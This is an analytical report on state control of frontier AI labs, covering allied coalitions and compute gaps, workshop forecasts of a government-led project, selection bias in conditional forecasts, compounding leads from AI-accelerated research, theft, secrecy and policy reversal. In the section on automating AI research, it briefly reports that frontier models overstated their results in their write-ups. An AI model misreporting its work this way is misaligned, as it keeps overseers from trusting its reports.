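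MacAskill also lists threats that allies could make. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, and others could close their markets or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. He admits that much of this is far from anything governments would do today. Japan and South Korea would find it especially hard to carry out such threats because they depend on American military protection. But he argues that the threats need not be very convincing, because the United States would give up so little.

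The weakness of the plan is that Washington is more likely to join if it gives up less control, but the project then does less to prevent an American monopoly on AGI. MacAskill thinks agreement would become more likely if American leaders expected AI to start improving itself explosively. They would then care more about security and speed than about cost, and allies afraid of losing all influence might take much greater risks. But the American government might also become less willing to let six of the nine countries decide when it could use its own most powerful technology.

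Allies have a simpler reason to join, since they may otherwise have no say. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed them how quickly they could lose access.

### Countries outside the project

Any country could earn good standing by not training models above the threshold without permission and not attacking members. In return, it would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members.

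This would be a good deal for most countries, because they have no frontier lab to give up, but it looks poor for China. China has about a sixth of the world's population and would receive roughly 1% of the shares. In return, its labs would need the project's permission for every training run above the threshold, and the United States would have the largest vote on each request. China could also join and buy more shares, but only from the 23% on sale.

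If China refused to join, the trade ban would be hard to enforce against open-weight models such as Kimi and Qwen, which might gain users in countries that disliked the project's terms. The number of serious competitors would then fall only inside the coalition. Belfield would exclude China from joint development because of the risk of theft, but his partnership could share test results and accept inspections to reassure China.

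### Could a coalition without the United States reach the frontier?

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They count the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. Their US total is smaller than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone two months later, so they must have missed most of the world's chips, though the shares may still be about right.

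Those 79,000 chips are about as many as Huawei's Horinger site has, so they could train a 10^26 model in about a month if they could all work together. A coalition could therefore already match the training runs behind most of this year's Claude models. Competing with a leading lab is harder, because the lab also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers, and it keeps adding more chips.

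The table shows estimates of how far behind OpenAI a coalition would be because of its chips alone. They use the same formula and 24-fold growth rate as the estimate for merging American labs, and assume the coalition has equally good methods. The middle row applies the 5.5% share implied by the H100 counts to a world total of 13.5 million H100-equivalents, a total based on Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. The last row is based on the assumptions that each new European chip does the work of four H100s and that OpenAI's supply quadruples every year.

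| Coalition's chips | H100-equivalents | OpenAI's at that time | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters in the G7 outside the United States, late 2025 | 79,000 | 1.7 million | 12 months |
| A 5.5% share of all AI chips, late 2025 | 740,000 | 1.7 million | 3 months |
| Five planned European "gigafactories", end of 2027 | 2 million | 27 million | 10 months |

The middle row is too optimistic, because many of those chips are busy serving customers and some may belong to American companies, whose hardware the blueprint recommends avoiding. A lag of around a year seems more realistic if the coalition can keep up with the growth in American spending. That looks affordable on the blueprint's projections, which put the cost of the leading computing cluster at about $21 billion in 2028, but the blueprint acknowledges that other forecasts for that year run to hundreds of billions.

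It is also generous to assume that the project's methods would be as good as those of the leading labs. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who would have to leave American labs, and citations don't show who knows how to run a frontier training project. Meta narrowed its gap with the leading labs partly by hiring people who do, but it offered pay that governments would struggle to match.

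The coalition would also depend on American chips, as the blueprint acknowledges in a footnote. The US government could restrict exports of them if it saw the project as a serious rival. The Netherlands could respond by withholding chipmaking machines, but the coalition itself would need the chips made with those machines.

So far, mid-sized countries have been more cautious. *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026) reports that the two countries showcased their AI alliance at a Canadian conference in September 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) describes Canada's approach as building domestic capacity and joining coalitions on particular issues. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that such countries can't match American or Chinese AI individually but can preserve meaningful freedom of choice together, which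 is a more modest aim than reaching the frontier.

A coalition model a year behind the frontier would also have to compete with free Chinese models, the best of which was only about three months behind in early December 2026. Abecassis and colleagues reply that governments may stop labs from releasing open weights once models become dangerous enough, and that countries shouldn't rely on foreign software for defence. On that view, the project is mainly insurance, since it could be the only advanced AI its members controlled if the United States and China both closed off their best models. While good open-weight models remain available, the project would probably add a weak competitor.

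## When forecasts based on these assumptions fail

Predictions about what nationalisation or a treaty would do to the frontier labs are conditional on an event that may never happen. If it does happen, a government may control only some of the labs or fail to keep their secrets, and the change that follows may have another cause.

### How likely is a government-led project?

The most careful estimate comes from six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy, who met online for three hours. The experts had experience at the Defense Department, the CIA and a national laboratory, among other places. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes how the group assumed that someone in the United States develops, by the end of 2035, the first AI system that makes leading research teams ten times as fast at improving AI algorithms. They then estimated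 how likely it was that a government-led project would build that system.

The organisers counted a project as government-led only if the government decides when training starts and stops and also acquires the finished model. Each participant first gave a private estimate, then read the others' pseudonymous estimates and reasons. They also looked at data on 35 past American innovations and joined a discussion before giving a final estimate. They did not have to reach a consensus.

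Their average was 34%, with the forecasters at 28% and the policy experts at 40%. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain a perfectly informed forecaster's answer, and these ranges ran from 11% to 61% on average. The first two columns of the table show how the participants divided the 34% among five forms of project, and the third shows what each form would mean for competition.

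| Form of project | Probability | Effect on the number of independent labs |
|---|---|---|
| The government coordinates or merges two or more labs | 14% | Falls if they merge |
| One private lab builds the system under contract | 9% | None |
| A government laboratory builds it from start to finish | 4% | None, unless the government bans private research |
| The government takes over a private project partway through | 4% | Falls by one if it takes the whole lab |
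| The government compels one private lab to build it | 3% | None |

The merger that Aschenbrenner predicted belongs in the first row, which also covers much looser arrangements. The 4% covers only a takeover partway through the decisive project, so it is not the chance of nationalisation in general. The organisers would count a lab that the government bought before the project began as a government laboratory, and they would not count a seizure after training had finished. Two participants thought officials were more likely to act after training, once they had seen impressive results.

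The historical data suggested a probability higher than 34%. The US government led 78% of the past megaprojects in the data but 23% of the AI developments, and weighting all five categories of innovation equally gives 59%. Eight participants raised their estimates after seeing these figures, but most changes were small. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the probability of a government project developing "transformative AI" was 13% at the time.

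The estimate depends heavily on when the system arrives. Four participants thought that if it came within the next several years, officials would probably not set up a project in time. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that Anthropic's algorithms are already improving two to three times as fast as before, mainly because of AI. That is well short of the tenfold threshold, but the US government had no frontier training project in early December 2026. If a lab crosses the threshold in 2027 or 2028, it will probably be a private one, so 13% now looks more realistic than 34%. A sudden scare could change this, since Washington imposed its June export controls only three days after Anthropic released the models. But those controls covered finished models, and a government-led project would have to control training.

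### The record of AI forecasts

AI has usually advanced faster than people expected, which strengthens the argument about timing. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI researchers did better overall but greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

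Company leaders made the opposite but smaller mistake of expecting progress too soon. Todd found that what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months.

Some forecasts were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same survey's forecast for a computer security test was 20 points too low. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February 2026 that actual progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario *AI 2027* had described. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%.

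These scores measure how well people predict technology, but state control is partly a political question, and superforecasters know politics better. Still, a wrong technical forecast can make a political forecast wrong too. A forecaster who expects the decisive system in 2033 assumes Congress has time to pass a budget for a national project, but Congress won't have that time if the system arrives in 2028.

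### When nationalisation looks like the cause

Suppose there is a 30% chance that one American lab makes a sudden jump in capability. The government has a 50% chance of nationalising that lab if the jump occurs, and a 5% chance of nationalising the leading lab if it doesn't. The American lead over China is 12 months after a jump and three months otherwise. Nationalisation itself does not affect the lead.

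| What happens | Probability | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Jump, then nationalisation | 15% | 12 months |
| Jump, no nationalisation | 15% | 12 months |
| No jump, nationalisation | 3.5% | 3 months |
| No jump, no nationalisation | 66.5% | 3 months |

The average lead in the cases with nationalisation is (15 × 12 + 3.5 × 3) / 18.5, or 10.3 months. In the other cases it is (15 × 12 + 66.5 × 3) / 81.5, or 4.7 months. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict that the lead will be, on average, more than twice as long if the government nationalises a lab, but a minister who nationalised one for that reason would not lengthen the lead.

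The error can even hide harm caused by nationalisation. If nationalisation shortened every lead by a third, the average lead would still be 6.9 months with nationalisation, compared with 4.7 months without it.

The bias reverses if something different triggers nationalisation. Suppose the government acts because China has caught up, with the same probabilities as before. The American lead is one month if China has caught up and six months if not. The average lead is then about two months with nationalisation and five without, so nationalisation appears to shorten the lead. Three participants in the 2025 workshop mentioned national security as a reason for a government project, particularly if China seemed close to matching the United States. Others mentioned impressive results at a private lab. A forecaster who doesn't know which trigger is more likely can't tell the direction of the bias.

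*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes the same problem with elections. If a bad economy helps the opposition win and then continues, a forecast will link the opposition's victory to a bad economy that the victory did not cause. One remedy is to compare cases that are alike in everything but the decision. In the first example, the lead after a jump is 12 months with or without nationalisation, which correctly shows no effect. Ten such yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which are too many to ask people about but not too many for an AI forecaster. The forecaster must leave out circumstances that nationalisation itself changes, such as how many researchers resign, because holding those constant would hide part of its effect.

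AI forecasters now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse at conditional ones about a year before Alexander wrote. The institute is now using a computer strategy game to study causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a government.

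Estimates that start from a mechanism, such as how much time pooled chips would save, avoid this selection problem because they compare the same labs with and without a merger. They fail if the mechanism changes or the government has less control than the forecaster assumed.

### Leads that compound

If AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, the lab with the best model may also improve fastest, which would compound its lead. Estimates in months usually leave this out because they treat a lab's advantage as a one-time gain.

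*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models two competing economies. In the model, better AI is used more widely, which teaches developers how to improve it and brings in income for more hardware. Imitation and slow investment work against the leader. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, early leads faded in some and grew into lasting dominance in others. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it, so it is better for showing which forces matter than for predicting dates.

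A simplified version shows why this matters for state control. If feedback makes a lead grow at a yearly rate *f* and imitation shrinks it at a rate *d*, a lead of *L* months becomes

*L* × e^((*f* − *d*) × *t*)

after *t* years. Take the four months that merging three equal American labs might gain. If imitation is stronger than feedback by 0.3, only 2.2 months remain after two years. If feedback is stronger by 0.3, the four months grow to 7.3.

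In Sytsma's model, a lead can compound through AI that improves itself. A company with many customers can also pull ahead by learning from them and reinvesting its revenue. A secret national project that sold nothing would give up that advantage, while its commercial rivals would keep it.

There is now good evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 times when other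 labs' models are included.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated that a doubling would require algorithms to have improved two to three times as fast, because capability also depends on chips. If experiments and researchers' labour matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive, because algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour's productivity. Each new discovery also takes more work than the last, which raises her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

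Speeding up does not necessarily extend a lab's lead, though. If a leader and a follower both double their pace, the gap in points stays the same and the lag in months halves. Leads compound only if the leader gains more from AI than its rivals do. Even then, computing power reduces the difference. If AI makes the leader's researchers ten times as productive and the follower's six times, Cotra's square-root rule implies that the leader's algorithms improve only 29% faster than the follower's.

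Davidson breaks the feedback into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. He thinks the evidence from Anthropic greatly strengthens the case for the first step but only slightly for the second, where a shortage of computing power could still slow the whole process.

Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. But neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor a similar index, MCI, shows a matching change in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which a test of predicting one fragment of text at a time would miss. If the fall in loss came from delayed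 human research, as gw suggests, it is weak evidence that AI is improving itself.

Other evidence suggests that leads have not compounded so far. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI despite the early acceleration at OpenAI that nostalgebraist describes. If leads already compounded, that acceleration should have kept widening OpenAI's lead. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a method that rivals soon learned to use.

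AI also has trouble coming up with new research ideas. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked frontier models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. These results are compatible with a doubling at Anthropic, because AI could be speeding up programming and experiments there while people still supply most of the important ideas.

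If leads start to compound, forecasts that the labs will stay close together or that a government can restore competition later will be wrong. Sytsma finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small, and that almost nothing stops a lead based on self-improving AI once it is established. The clearest sign of compounding would be a gap in points between first and second place that widened over several consecutive releases. In August 2026 that gap was 0.8 points, well within the margin of error.

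### Labs outside the rules

The most capable lab sets the frontier, so one capable lab outside an agreement can make a forecast based on the labs inside it wrong. Suppose a limit covers every current frontier lab, and five labs outside it each have a 10% chance per year of passing the limit. If their chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will pass it within a year. This risk is easy to underestimate because each lab on its own looks unlikely to succeed.

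Better algorithms gradually raise those chances by making more capable models possible with the same number of chips. But followers learn a great deal from the labs ahead of them. If the leaders stop at a limit, outsiders may catch up quickly and then slow down because they have nobody left to copy.

Governments also can't enforce a limit on open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Barnett and Scher expect developers to release very capable open models by default if governments intervene only lightly. They also list bringing in other AI projects, at home and abroad, among the unsolved problems of an American national project.

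Forecasters who assume complete control will overestimate how much the frontier slows and how far the number of serious rivals falls. The error would show when a model from outside the agreement beat every model inside it on a private benchmark. Public benchmarks would give false alarms, because makers of open-weight models seem to tune their models to those benchmarks.

The workshop's 34% has a related limit, because it covers only the first system to pass the threshold. If a government project won by three months and the other labs continued, there could be several such systems by the end of the year. Readers would then learn little from the forecast about later competition, even if it was right about who came first.

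### Theft and departing staff

A rival can also catch up by stealing a controlled lab's models or hiring people who know how to build them. Theft and hiring have different effects over time. Suppose a follower is 8 points behind and gains 10 points a year, while the leader gains 14. The follower could steal the leader's best model, or it could hire enough of the leader's researchers to match the leader's pace.

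| | Gap now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither happens | 8 points | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| The follower steals the best model | 0 points | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| The follower hires the leader's researchers | 8 points | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Stealing a model closes the gap at once, but the gap reopens because the thief still doesn't know how to make the next model. After two years, the follower that hired researchers has done as well as the thief, and it does better from then on. A thief could do better than the table implies if it used the stolen model to speed up its own research.

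Securing a model's weights protects only part of a lead. The weights are computer files that can stay at one guarded site, but many important methods are ideas that a researcher can remember. Barnett and Scher therefore treat the security of weights and of algorithmic secrets as separate problems.

State control could cause labs to lose staff. One workshop participant thought nationalisation might backfire if many employees resigned in protest, and another expected employees to leave a lab under state compulsion for another company or a foreign competitor. A third pointed out that military control might shut out foreign nationals, on whom the leading labs depend heavily.

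The risk of theft may also grow as AI gets better at hacking. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model. If the chance of such a theft from a national project were 15% a year, the chance of at least one over three years would be 39%.

Theft and researchers' departures shorten leads, so forecasts of a large, lasting lead for a merged project will tend to be too high. Departures are fairly easy to track from researchers' new employers and the companies they start, but theft is harder to detect because the thief will try to hide it. A sudden improvement at a lab with no matching increase in chips, staff or published research could be a sign of theft, though Moonshot's efficient models show that good engineering can produce a similar pattern.

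### When a government changes its mind

Forecasts about state control often implicitly assume that the control will last. The workshop participants named the American presidential elections of 2028 and 2032 as major sources of uncertainty. If a government has a 20% chance each year of abandoning a policy, the policy has a 41% chance of surviving four years. Courts, budgets and lobbying can end a policy sooner, and the export controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days.

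Some interventions are much easier to undo than others. A government can lift a limit on training in a day, and the labs can then use the methods and chips they have built up. It can't easily split a merged project back into three companies, because their staff have new jobs, their methods are mixed together and their customers have gone elsewhere. Intelsat, for example, remained a single organisation when it was privatised in 2001. So after a reversal, forecasts of slower progress will fail quickly, but the number of labs may stay low for years.

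Control over labs can weaken before anything officially changes if the labs expect it to be reversed. A lab that expects a limit to end after the next election has good reason to keep buying chips and to save its best ideas for later. Partners in a merged project may withhold secrets from each other if they expect to become competitors again.

Early signs that these forecasts are failing would include waivers for particular labs, funding delays, and unusually large chip purchases by labs that are not allowed to use the chips for training. A policy's legal basis is a rough guide to how long it will last, because a law passed by Congress is harder to reverse than a president's order.

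### Progress that outsiders can't see

All of these signs depend on information that labs may keep secret. In the public version of its assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind them. Kaplan notes that labs also rarely share data on pretraining loss.

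Secrecy can make a correct forecast look wrong. Suppose one lab's public models are three months ahead of another's, and the leader waits five months before releasing a finished model while the follower waits one. The real gap is 3 + 5 − 1, or seven months. The government then takes control of the leader and makes it wait 12 months. If nothing else changes, the real gap is still seven months, but the follower's public models will eventually be four months ahead. A forecast that state control would leave the gap unchanged would then look wrong.

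The opposite mistake is just as possible. If officials announce breakthroughs that nobody can test, outsiders may believe in a lead that doesn't exist.

Even deciding whether a forecast came true could be difficult. To identify the tenfold system, the workshop's organisers suggested a trial in which some research teams would work for ten weeks without modern AI and others for one week with it. If nobody ran the trial, experts familiar with the system would decide. If the system belonged to a secret government project, those experts would probably need security clearances and might not be free to publish their answer.

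Poor visibility also weakens deterrence between states. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which governments keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. Security has to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing models but weak enough for rival governments to see what is being built. If secrecy improves too much, governments won't know whom to threaten, and a forecast that such threats will hold everyone back will fail.

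Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Secrecy would add to this difficulty. If labs disclosed less about unreleased models, took longer to release them and stopped giving outside evaluators access, forecasters should widen their estimates of the gap in both directions.

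### Forecasts that leave governments out

A forecaster can't avoid these problems by assuming governments will do nothing. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five labs on model quality, data, computing power, talent and the automation of their own research to predict which company would lead at the end of 2026. Google had the best average rank, at 2.0, followed by Anthropic at 2.6 and OpenAI at 2.8. But FutureSearch gave more weight to talent and automation, so it chose Anthropic.

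That looked like a good choice in early December, when Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index. But none of the five factors covered government action. If the question had been about the best model on sale on 20 June, the answer would have been OpenAI's, because Claude Fable 5 was offline.

A forecaster can allow for government restrictions by estimating a lab's chances with and without them, then weighting each estimate by its probability. Suppose a lab has a 60% chance of leading at the end of the year if the government leaves it alone and 30% if the government restricts it, and the chance of restriction is 20%. The lab's overall chance is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%, or 54%. The correction is small for one year, but over five years a 20% annual risk gives a 67% chance of at least one restriction. The risk also falls mainly on the leaders, since Washington's interventions in June concerned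 the newest and most capable models. Forecasts that leave out government action will therefore tend to overestimate how long a leader stays in front.

Past trends already include the effects of state action. For years, American limits on chip exports have affected the gap between American and Chinese labs. Anyone who extends that trend assumes that the limits will continue and work about as well as before, which is itself a forecast about governments.

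The division between state control and private development also oversimplifies the present situation. The workshop's organisers described two cases that would not count as a government-led project. In one, the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and can stop it, but never does. In the other, the law requires companies to hand over a copy of certain models after training. A combination of the two could count. By the end of 2026, the US government had early access to some models and had twice restricted who could use new ones, but had not taken charge of a training run.

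Separate forecasts for each government power would be more useful than one forecast for nationalisation. Officials might gain the power to inspect a model, delay its release, choose its customers, stop its training or merge its maker with a rival. In 2026 the US government used at least some of the first three powers. Delaying a release leaves a lab's research intact, while stopping its training or merging it with a rival would change the competition to build the best model.
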